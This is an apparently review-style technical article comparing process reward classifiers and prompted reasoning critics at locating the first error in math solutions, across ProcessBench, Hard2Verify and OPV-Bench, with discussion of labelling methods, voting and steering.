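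The final classifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 73.5 and 78.3. Both beat GPT-4o (61.9) and QwQ-32B-Preview (71.5), but o1-mini scored much higher, at 87.9. The 7B model's lead over QwQ-32B-Preview came entirely from the two Olympiad-level subsets, where earlier classifiers had done worst. On Omni-MATH, the 7B model located 55.2% of errors and QwQ-32B-Preview 55.7%, but the 7B model accepted 83.0% of the error-free solutions and QwQ-32B-Preview 68.0%. The classifiers' advantage is specific to this kind of test, since the 72B model does far worse on proofs by frontier models.

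A prompted critic thus supplied part of the labels for a classifier that beat it by 12 points with about a tenth of its parameters. This may be because some of the critic's mistakes were filtered out, since a wrong label from the critic stays in the data only if the Monte Carlo labels contain the same mistake. The Monte Carlo labels also draw on the known final answers, which a critic does not see during the ProcessBench test. The classifier therefore learned from information that the critic lacked. Because it also learned from the critic's labels, its score does not show that a classifier trained without a critic's help can outperform one.

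### Cleaning up Monte Carlo labels

Ding and colleagues tried to improve Monte Carlo labels without a large critic, using a 1.5B model to write both the solutions and the continuations. The model first attempted each training problem 64 or 128 times, and they used its success rate to judge how far to trust its labels. They kept the problems it solved often, treated solutions with correct answers as free of errors, and labelled only the solutions with wrong answers step by step.

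They then divided each step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capped the result at 1. If three of eight continuations from a step succeed on a problem that the model solves 75% of the time, the corrected label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. They applied these soft labels to the last two steps before the apparent error, because the true error often comes slightly earlier than the Monte Carlo labels indicate.

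A classifier trained on 101,000 such solutions scored 56.8. A second classifier, SCAN-Pro, scored 59.1 after training on 197,000 solutions, some of them from two other models. Ding and colleagues conclude that they surpassed human labels, but SCAN-Pro's lead over the classifier trained on PRM800K's human labels comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN-Pro scored 45.9 and the PRM800K classifier scored 50.7. SCAN-Pro also passed only 47.8% of the sound solutions there, while the PRM800K classifier passed 87.3%.

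Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to identify continuations that reached the right answer by correcting the step being labeled, and counted those continuations as failures. On 128,000 solutions, this raised the classifier's score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then had the trained classifier score its own training data, replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores, and trained again. After several rounds, the classifier, NAIT, scored 57.4.

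The choice of solutions to label also matters. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), 40,000 examples chosen for their uncertainty produced a better classifier than automatically labelled sets of 200,000 to 500,000. Some groups have replaced the continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer, and classifiers trained on its labels beat those trained on Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FOVER, which obtains accurate step labels from formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle, but only for reasoning that such tools can check.

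### Training from final answers alone

A cheaper option is to give up step labels and train only on whether each solution reached the right answer. The classifier must then work out for itself which step was to blame. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is sound only if every step is. Their classifier, LCA, outputs a probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. Training combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

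P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest for the steps with the highest error probabilities. A smaller α gives these steps more weight. With step probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, P is 0.65 for α = 1 and 0.89 for α = 0.2. When the final answer is wrong, training pushes P towards 1, mainly by raising the step probabilities that are already high. When the answer is right, training lowers all the step probabilities.

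Jia and colleagues tried taking the highest p_t, which follows the principle more directly, but the classifier learned to judge only the complete solution and gave uninformative scores to every earlier step. The weighted sum prevents this by giving each step some influence.

LCA scored 40.2 with a 7B base model and 37.6 with a 3B one. Ordinary Monte Carlo labels on the same Math-Shepherd solutions gave 27.8 and 21.8. Ding and colleagues' method scored only 29.1 on this data with the 7B model, so its success probably owes a lot to its choice of problems and solutions.

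Jia and colleagues acknowledge that LCA still trails classifiers trained on human step labels, and one of their experiments suggests why. They reduced the step labels on human-labelled solutions from PRM800K to a single label for each solution. A classifier trained on these labels came close to one trained on every step label. Losing the error's location therefore seems to matter less than the unreliability of final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed.

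In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) deliberately trains a value function. His model, TCRM, learns to predict at every token the score it will give the finished response. Trained on mathematics solutions with outcome labels, it scored 44.9 on ProcessBench. This doesn't show that TCRM is better than LCA, because the base models and data differ. ImplicitPRM, an older method tested in both papers, scored 43.2 in Nikulkov's comparison and 32.5 with Jia and colleagues' 7B model. The classifier uPRM, trained without correctness labels, averages 48 in the figures collected by *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026).

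Outcome labels can also supplement a small number of human ones. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. Their classifier estimates how likely each step is to break a sound solution or repair a broken one. A break probability of 0.9 lowers a score of 1 to 0.1. If the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of adding an error, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The final answer can then inform the scores of earlier steps without assuming that an error is permanent. The method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% on average at guiding a search through partial solutions, which depends more on making good choices than on locating errors exactly.

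### Labels from reasoning models

The highest scores for 7B classifiers come from a simpler change, using a better critic to label the training data. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* trained a classifier on 100,000 solutions labelled by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and it scored about 67. Zhang and colleagues had trained theirs on 860,000 solutions labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and it scored 46.5. Both classifiers started from the same model. The solutions differed, but the better critic is probably the main reason for such a large gain with much less data.

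The ActPRM classifier reduces the need for labelling by using several scoring heads on one shared network. QwQ-32B labels a solution only if the heads' scores differ or show low confidence at some step up to the first apparent error. This reduced a pool of 1.06 million solutions to 563,030. ActPRM scored 75.0, and ActPRM-X, which continues training from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 76.0. Universal-PRM, an earlier classifier trained on votes among a critic's answers to different prompts, had scored 74.3.

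The table compares classifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the easiest and hardest subsets.

| Classifier | Source of labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Final answers | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| TCRM | Final answers | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| NAIT | Monte Carlo, corrected with a 7B critic | 77.9 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
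| SCAN-Pro | Monte Carlo, corrected without a critic | 80.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a 72B critic | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Universal-PRM | Votes from a prompted critic | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| ActPRM | QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 67.0 | 75.0 |

On GSM8K, cleaned-up Monte Carlo labels are nearly as good as a strong critic's. On Omni-MATH, the five classifiers in the table trained without a strong critic score at most 44.3, while the three trained with one score above 66. The lower group includes the classifier trained on human labels from PRM800K, but that dataset covers only MATH problems, so the result may underestimate what human labels could do for harder ones. A strong critic doesn't guarantee a high score, since the classifier trained on all of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels got only 36.1.

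Better data has therefore brought classifiers level with most of the critics of 2024. It is less clear whether they can match the critics that now label their data. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* measured QwQ-32B at 81.6, more than six points above ActPRM, but the single-critique score cited above for the same model, 74.5, is slightly below ActPRM's. Progress in classifiers has also slowed. In June 2026, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* still used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was then a year and a half old, as its state-of-the-art baseline. The ActPRM paper proposes larger base models and stronger labellers as the next step, and these might bring classifiers closer to the best critics.

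## How much of the critics' lead comes from model strength and thinking time?

o1-mini beat the best classifier of 2024 by 31 points on ProcessBench, but the two checkers differed in their base models, in the number of tokens they spent on each solution and in their training. OpenAI has not disclosed o1-mini's size, so outsiders cannot divide its lead among these causes. Open models allow cleaner comparisons, because experimenters can change one factor while holding another fixed.

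### The same model, prompted and trained

Zhang and colleagues built their classifiers on two models that Zheng and colleagues had also tested as prompted critics. The table compares each model as a classifier and as a prompted critic. The critics' scores come from a vote over eight critiques. "Filtered labels" are those on which Monte Carlo labelling and a prompted critic agreed.

| Base model | Use | Average balanced F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
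|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 19.9 | 6.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Classifier, PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Classifier, filtered labels | 73.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 45.5 | 19.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Classifier, filtered labels | 78.3 | 64.8 | 78.8 |

Training raised the 72B model's score by 33 points and the 7B model's by up to 54, even though the critics had eight attempts at each solution. The gain came from finding more errors. On Omni-MATH, the trained 72B model located more than three times as many errors as the prompted one, but it accepted fewer of the correct solutions.

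The table also shows that model strength matters much more for prompting than for classification. Going from 7B to 72B raised the critic's score by 26 points and the classifier's by 5. Size had a similar effect on other prompted models. Llama-3.1 rose from 5.1 at 8B to 52.7 at 70B, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 rose from 32.6 at 7B to 61.2 at 72B, although it scored slightly lower at 32B (49.3) than at 14B (52.2).

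These comparisons overstate the classifiers' advantage in two ways. Qwen2.5-Math models specialise in solving problems and make poor critics for their size. When prompted as a critic, the general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 16 points higher than the 72B math model, so the 72B classifier leads the general model by only 17 points, compared with 33 over the math model. Part of the gain also comes from the filtered labels, which drew on known final answers and on the general model's critiques.

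None of these base models was a reasoning model. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Process Reward Models That Think*, using models that do reason at length, including R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used each base model as a prompted critic, as a classifier trained on all of PRM800K (712,000 step labels), and as a critic fine-tuned on 1,000 written checks that covered only 8,000 step labels.

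The trained critic beat both alternatives on ProcessBench, scoring up to 8 points higher than classifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels. So a reasoning model trained to write out its checks can do better than one trained as a classifier, even with far less data. However, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the 1,000 example checks, so the smaller model may have acquired some of QwQ's skill.

### One critique or eight

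QwQ-32B-Preview's score of 71.5 came from a vote over eight critiques. Zheng and colleagues also give scores for a single greedy critique on each subset of ProcessBench, and the table shows the average of those scores.

| Prompted critic | One greedy critique | Vote over eight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.1 | 5.1 | −9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.8 | 32.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.2 | 49.3 | +4.1 |
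| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 61.2 | +2.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 | +22.4 |

The vote changed the scores of most of the 17 open models by only a few points, and it lowered the scores of three. QwQ-32B-Preview is the main exception. With one greedy critique, it scored 7 points below the 7B classifier trained on PRM800K and only 4 points above Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer.

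With one critique each, only three of the 19 critics would have beaten that classifier, instead of five. GPT-4o and o1-mini would still beat it, because Zheng and colleagues ran each only once per solution. Voting therefore explains most of the best open critic's lead but none of o1-mini's.

On OlympiadBench, a single greedy critique by QwQ-32B-Preview located 37.8% of the errors and passed 31.9% of the sound solutions. The vote raised these figures to 61.4% and 54.6%. These gains suggest that the vote did more than make the critic stricter, since strictness alone would have improved its score on flawed solutions but lowered it on sound ones.

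A likely explanation is that many of the single critiques never reached a usable verdict, which counts as a failure on either kind of solution. Khalifa and colleagues found many such cases when they prompted reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions. Some models started solving the problem from scratch and gave the verdict in the wrong format. Others ran out of tokens or repeated themselves endlessly. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also saw reasoning models loop under greedy decoding on hard tasks, and switched to random sampling to prevent it.

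An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 40% of critiques end without a verdict, and that when the model does give one, it is always right on the same 75% of solutions and always wrong on the rest. A single critique is then right 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75). The chance that all eight critiques lack a verdict is less than 0.1%, so a vote that ignores missing verdicts is right about 75% of the time. Voting raises the score by 30 points without improving the model's judgement.

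Zheng and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this explanation because it compared one critique produced by greedy decoding with a vote over eight sampled critiques. Switching to sampling might have produced much of the gain even without a vote, and they give no score for a single sampled critique that would test this.

### Thinking for longer

A model can also use more tokens by writing one longer critique. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they think before answering. Pandit and colleagues tested different settings on their own, harder benchmark and measured balanced F1 over individual steps.

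Raising reasoning effort from low to high lifted gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% relative to its low-effort score. For the two gpt-oss models, thinking time mattered more than model size. At low effort, the 120B model led by less than 2 points, but the 20B model at high effort beat the 120B model at low effort by more than 9.

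A critic that labels steps more accurately may not be better at locating the first error. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B scored only 45.3 when the prompt asked directly for the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues varied effort only when asking for step labels, so their experiment does not measure how much thinking time helps a critic locate the first error.

Longer critiques are not always more accurate. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to check solutions, its accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were common at 7,000 to 8,000. Hard solutions probably need longer checks, so the length itself may not have caused the mistakes. But many of the longest checks got stuck in loops or never finished.

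Fine-tuning on the 1,000 example checks mostly fixed this problem, and the model's checks were then 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. With the same token budget, the fine-tuned critic outscored the prompted one by 7.2 points on part of ProcessBench. The benefit of thinking time therefore depends partly on whether the model has been trained to use it for checking.

### Why voting helped in one case and not in another

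Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many quick critiques could replace one slow one. They generated 32 low-effort outputs from gpt-oss-20B for each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took a majority vote on every step. They repeated the draw ten times for each number of votes. Voting did not meaningfully improve on a single low-effort output, and 16 votes performed far worse than one high-effort output.

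Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker has to work through the steps in order, so several rushed judgements can't replace one made with enough time.

The kind of mistake a critic makes may also matter, because voting favors the critic's most common verdict. Suppose a critic finds a subtle error in 30% of its attempts, declares the solution sound in 60%, and blames the wrong step in 10%. A vote over eight attempts would find the error only about 18% of the time, because "no error" would usually win.

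Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers pass nearly every step, so the low-effort gpt-oss-20B may well have done the same. QwQ-32B-Preview's failures on ProcessBench seem to have been more random, and voting can remove random failures. This explanation of the difference is an inference, since nobody has tested it by running both models on the same solutions with the same decoding.

In an experiment with linear equations, the same method produced opposite results. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) wrote solutions containing valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides for no obvious reason, and planted errors in two-thirds of them. The critics had to name the first wrong step. The table gives their accuracy with one greedy answer and with a vote over seven sampled answers.

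| Critic | Solutions | One answer | Vote over seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Sound | 24.7 | 95.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Flawed, wrong final answer | 23.1 | 6.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Flawed, right final answer | 24.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Sound | 57.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Flawed, wrong final answer | 45.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Flawed, right final answer | 31.4 | 80.0 |

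The vote raised gpt-oss-20B's overall accuracy from 24.1% to 35.1%, but the gain came from sound solutions, and the model almost stopped locating errors in flawed ones. Qwen3-14B, which Mazdarani and Toxtli had fine-tuned on similar equations, improved on all three kinds of solution. As on ProcessBench, the comparison mixes the effect of voting with that of sampling.

Using different models as judges does not remove the danger if they tend to miss the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding such judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

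### Counting objections instead of votes

If critics usually miss an error, one well-founded objection should count for more than several approvals. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, rejecting a proof as soon as any one of several checks found a flaw. Adding checks kept improving their results under this "pessimistic" rule but barely changed them under majority voting.

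The invented critic above raises some objection to the flawed solution in 40% of checks, so the chance of at least one objection in eight checks is 98% (1 − 0.6⁸). The rule also increases false alarms. If the critic wrongly objects to a sound solution in 5% of checks, the rule will reject 34% of sound solutions after eight checks.

Huang and colleagues' best version limits the waste by checking the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stopping once it finds an error. A proof needs at most seven checks over three rounds. On 300 proofs from a grading benchmark, this method raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78.0 with one ordinary check to 84.9. The model caught about 84% of the flawed proofs, up from roughly 68%, but accepted 86% of the sound ones, down from 92%.

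Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini rejected a proof that the benchmark listed as correct, and found critical errors in 10 of them. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. The rule therefore suits strong critics better than weak ones.

On GPT-5-mini, pessimistic checking also improved results more per token than longer thinking did. So Pandit and colleagues' finding that parallel critiques add nothing seems to apply to majority votes, not to parallel checking in general. However, Huang and colleagues only asked whether each proof was sound, so their results do not show that the method locates the first error better.

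A related method proposes errors in one stage and tests each proposal in a second, which should reduce false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) evaluated it with gpt-oss on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. When the critics were several agents debating each other, the method caught 80.8% of the flawed solutions without rejecting any sound ones, compared with 71.2% for voting.

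### Why writing could help at all

Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' lead to their ability to think before judging. Khalifa and colleagues write that classifiers, by contrast, "require fixed inference-time compute".

The difference arises because a classifier computes each step's score from an internal vector that has passed through each layer of the network once. A model with 30 layers therefore has 30 rounds of computation to judge a step, whether the step adds two numbers or applies a difficult theorem. A longer solution gives the network more to process in parallel, but no extra rounds.

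A critic feeds every token it writes back into the network. A 2,000-token critique from the same 30-layer model can therefore use up to 60,000 rounds of computation, and later rounds can build on earlier results. QwQ-32B-Preview used these extra rounds when it tested the false cosine identity at 30°. A classifier must either have learned to recognise the false identity or do the equivalent of this test within its layers. Running the classifier eight times doesn't help, because it produces the same scores each time.

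If this explanation is right, the critics' lead should grow as problems get harder. The evidence from ProcessBench is mixed. o1-mini's lead over the 72B classifier grows from 6 points on GSM8K to 13 on OlympiadBench and 11 on Omni-MATH. But QwQ-32B-Preview, even with eight votes, goes from 6 points ahead of the 7B classifier on GSM8K to 10 points behind it on OlympiadBench. Extra computation lets a critic spend more effort checking a hard step, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic will do so effectively.

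Neither pair isolates the effect of computation, since the models also differ in size and training. Khalifa and colleagues' comparison comes closer because the trained critic and the classifier had the same base model. The 72B classifier scored 78.3 without generating any text, so a fixed amount of computation clearly allows a good deal of checking.

### A "critique" direction inside reasoning models

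Phan and colleagues looked inside models for the source of a critic's ability. They studied Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought, including an arithmetic error, and each model had to continue from there.

In one problem, a woman collects 16 duck eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32B model repeated the error in its thinking and concluded that she earned $20. In its final answer, however, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the correction.

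On grade-school problems, the three R1 models reached the right answer despite an uncorrected error in their thinking in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer without an explicit correction in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. It also occurred on unpublished problems, which the models could not have memorised. When the question was hidden, the 32B model still recovered in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when it could see the question. Hiding the question is a weaker control than it looks, because the corrupted thinking still contained the numbers needed to redo the sum. A model could get 3 + 4 right the second time without having noticed that it was wrong the first time. Silent recovery from the models' own mistakes was also very rare, occurring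 in at most 1.9% of all cases.

To find what the recoveries had in common, the researchers recorded the model's internal vectors while it wrote its final answers to 1,000 problems. They did this once with a planted error and once without, and used only pairs in which both answers were right. The critique vector v is the average difference:

v = average of (h_error − h_clean),

where h_error and h_clean are the internal vectors at the same layer, averaged over the words of the answer. When Phan and colleagues translated v into the tokens it most favours, the lists included "Nope", "wrongly", "Wait" and "however".

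They then changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of this vector at one layer as the model worked:

h_steered = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the state associated with recovery, and a negative α pushes it away. With α = 1, the share of errors the models located on ProcessBench rose by about 5 points. Qwen3-4B's error accuracy on BIG-Bench Mistake, an older set of logic and arithmetic tasks, rose from 52% to 56%. Negative values made the models worse at finding errors. Since only the added vector changed, the direction has some causal influence on error detection.

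It is less clear what the vector represents. Steering sometimes made a model reject correct solutions more often, as with Qwen3-4B, and Phan and colleagues suggest that it pushes the model to revise correct reasoning. Part of the improvement could also come from the model flagging errors more readily in general, because a critic that is too lenient gains balanced F1 when it becomes a little stricter. In that case, steering would work somewhat like raising a classifier's threshold.

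Steering had little effect on ordinary problem-solving. The 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem. Steering improved error location by 5 points, which suggests that a plain prompt leaves some of a reasoning model's ability unused. This gain is much smaller than the 11 to 13 points that the gpt-oss models gained on step labels from thinking longer.

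## What happens on long proofs written by frontier models?

On ProcessBench, the best step classifiers trail strong reasoning models by only a few points. But its solutions came from models of 2024 or earlier, and most of its problems have a final answer that a script can check. Frontier models now write proofs, where every step needs support and there may be no final answer. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues released *Hard2Verify* to test checkers on this kind of work.

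### How Hard2Verify was built

The benchmark uses 80 problems from ten competitions, all published between July 2024 and July 2025. Nearly half come from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem. After Pandit and colleagues removed unusable outputs, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended problems, compared with 10.3% on ProcessBench.

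The 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours on the labels. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software and language models.

They graded strictly, marking a step wrong if it applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, left out a case, or used "follows" for a claim the proof had not justified. They also marked every step that rested on an earlier mistake as wrong. Under these rules, 780 of the 1,860 steps are wrong. Pandit and colleagues' percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely sound. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four sound solutions out of 72.

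### Most classifiers and older critics collapse

The table compares balanced F1 for locating the first error on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. The ProcessBench scores are those given earlier, and the ones for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct use a single greedy critique. The last two columns refer to Hard2Verify.

| Checker | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Errors located | Sound solutions passed |
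|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Critic | 84.6 | 69.7 | 62.7 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Critic | 83.5 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | – | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | – | 39.3 | 25.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Classifier | 78.3 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 55.6 |
| Universal-PRM | Classifier | 74.3 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Critic | – | 21.3 | 12.0 | 92.9 |
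| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 58.5 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 42.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Classifier | 42.1 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic | 55.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 97.6 |

Between ProcessBench and the second benchmark, GPT-5's score fell 15 points and the 72B classifier's fell 41, which widened GPT-5's lead from 6 points to 32. Prompting alone doesn't explain that lead, because ordinary prompted models did worse than the classifier. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

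Of the 23 critics tested, 14 scored higher than the 72B classifier, one of them by less than a tenth of a point, and all 14 are reasoning models. Every non-reasoning critic scored lower than the classifier, as did a few smaller reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B at 26.8.

The classifiers' scores are less certain than the critics'. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the 200 solutions to choose thresholds, and the reported percentages suggest that they scored the 72B classifier on the other 100, of which 18 were sound. With so few solutions, its score could easily be several points off, but not by enough to close the gap with GPT-5.

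Training data probably explains part of the classifier's drop in performance. Its labels came partly from Monte Carlo continuations, which need a known final answer, so it learned little or nothing from open-ended proofs. The 72B classifier also struggled to locate errors, flagging 64 of 82 flawed solutions but naming the right step in only 23 of them. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it flagged 148 of 158 flawed solutions and correctly located the first error in 107.

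### Are the classifiers worse than chance?

Pandit and colleagues say the Qwen classifiers perform "significantly below random guess", which they set at 50. That baseline is appropriate for a yes-or-no verdict but not for choosing one step from about nine.

Suppose that every solution has nine steps and a guesser returns −1 with probability q, otherwise picking a step at random. Correct accuracy is then q, error accuracy is (1 − q)/9, and

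balanced F1 = 2q(1 − q) / (1 + 8q).

Such a guesser can expect at most 12.5%, at q = 0.25. The 72B classifier's 37.3 is about three times that. Of the 29 checkers, only the two Skywork classifiers and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct score below 12.5.

### Weak checkers pass nearly every step

When the critics labelled every step, strong and weak models differed little on the correct steps. GPT-5 passed 94.4% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 98.4%. The weak critics scored low because they accepted almost every step, including most of the wrong ones. GPT-5 flagged 78.7% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 43.7%, GPT-4.1 14.1% and Llama 10.1%.

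Pandit and colleagues examined errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, had missed. In a solution to problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong because equality at a single point does not make two polynomials identical. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and handled only one of them.

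Both mistakes are omissions. A critic that only checks what is written can miss them, because the text may contain no false calculation. To catch them, it also has to identify what is missing from the argument.

Some critics don't check the calculations. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined failed critiques by Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The critic repeated the faulty working and approved it. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had settled on a verdict before writing the paragraph meant to justify it.

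To test this, they recorded the model's internal vectors at the paragraph break just before it judged a flawed step. They subtracted the average for wrongly accepted steps from the average for correctly rejected ones, then added the difference to the vectors in new critiques. The model became stricter, and in the bandage problem above it redid the sum and found the error. The vector at the break therefore influences the verdict, but the written check may also have an effect.

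The change also made the critic reject more sound solutions when it was applied everywhere. Zhou and colleagues' full method, VerifySteer, first estimates whether a solution is sound and then makes the critic more lenient or stricter. On Hard2Verify, it beat voting by 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

Universal-PRM has the opposite fault of flagging too many correct steps. Its balanced F1 on individual steps is 60.3, far above the 72B classifier's 35.5 and about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 60.4. It flags 48.4% of the wrong steps, but also 20% of the right ones. If those false alarms were independent, a correct nine-step solution would have none only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The actual figure is 27.8%, which is still low enough to severely reduce its score for locating the first error.

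### Do models miss their own mistakes?

The three models that wrote the solutions also served as critics, so Pandit and colleagues could compare how each judged its own work and the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them.

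Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low score on its own work may be due to errors that are harder to see rather than blindness to its own mistakes. All three critics found Claude's errors the easiest to catch, which suggests that the strength of the model that wrote a solution matters at least as much as whether the critic wrote it.

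Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model got right when writing a solution with the share that it labelled correctly when checking that solution. The share for checking was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign for automated checking.

However, the comparison sets a low bar. If a critic accepts every step, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share of steps that are correct. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. The result shows that the critics' objections were right more often than not, but a critic could meet this bar and still miss most of the errors.

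### A checker trained on experts' error locations

Reasoning models' raw chains of thought are hard to check in a different way from polished proofs, because they contain abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. *OPV*, from December 2025, first uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to condense the chain into the steps that lead to the answer. A trained critic then looks for the first error in the summary. This makes checking easier for people as well as models, but it relies on the summary keeping the original mistakes, because the critic can't find an error that the summariser has corrected.

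The critic, OPV-32B, started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In each round of training, the current version judged every solution several times, and experts annotated mainly the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed. Over all rounds, they labelled more than 40,000 solutions. Part of the training used a reward based on the distance between the predicted step and the true one:

reward = −1 if the critic confuses a flawed solution with a sound one, and λ^distance otherwise,

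where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, the exact step earns 1, a neighbouring step earns 0.5 and a step two away earns 0.25. A near miss therefore still teaches the model something, whereas balanced F1 gives it no credit.

The table shows accuracy on OPV-Bench, a set of 2,200 solutions held out from training. The models judged the solutions without reference answers, and each judgment was decided by a vote over eight samples.

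| Checker | Exact step | Within one step | Flawed or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B, trained critic | 71.9 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 61.7 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, prompted | 61.0 | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 57.9 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, classifier | 55.1 | 58.2 | 63.4 |

Training raised OPV-32B's accuracy at locating the exact step containing an error by 10 points over its base model, enough to beat much larger critics. But the test solutions come from the same annotation project as the training data, which favours OPV-32B. On ProcessBench, OPV-32B scored 80.9 on the same measure, below gpt-oss-120B's 84.7.

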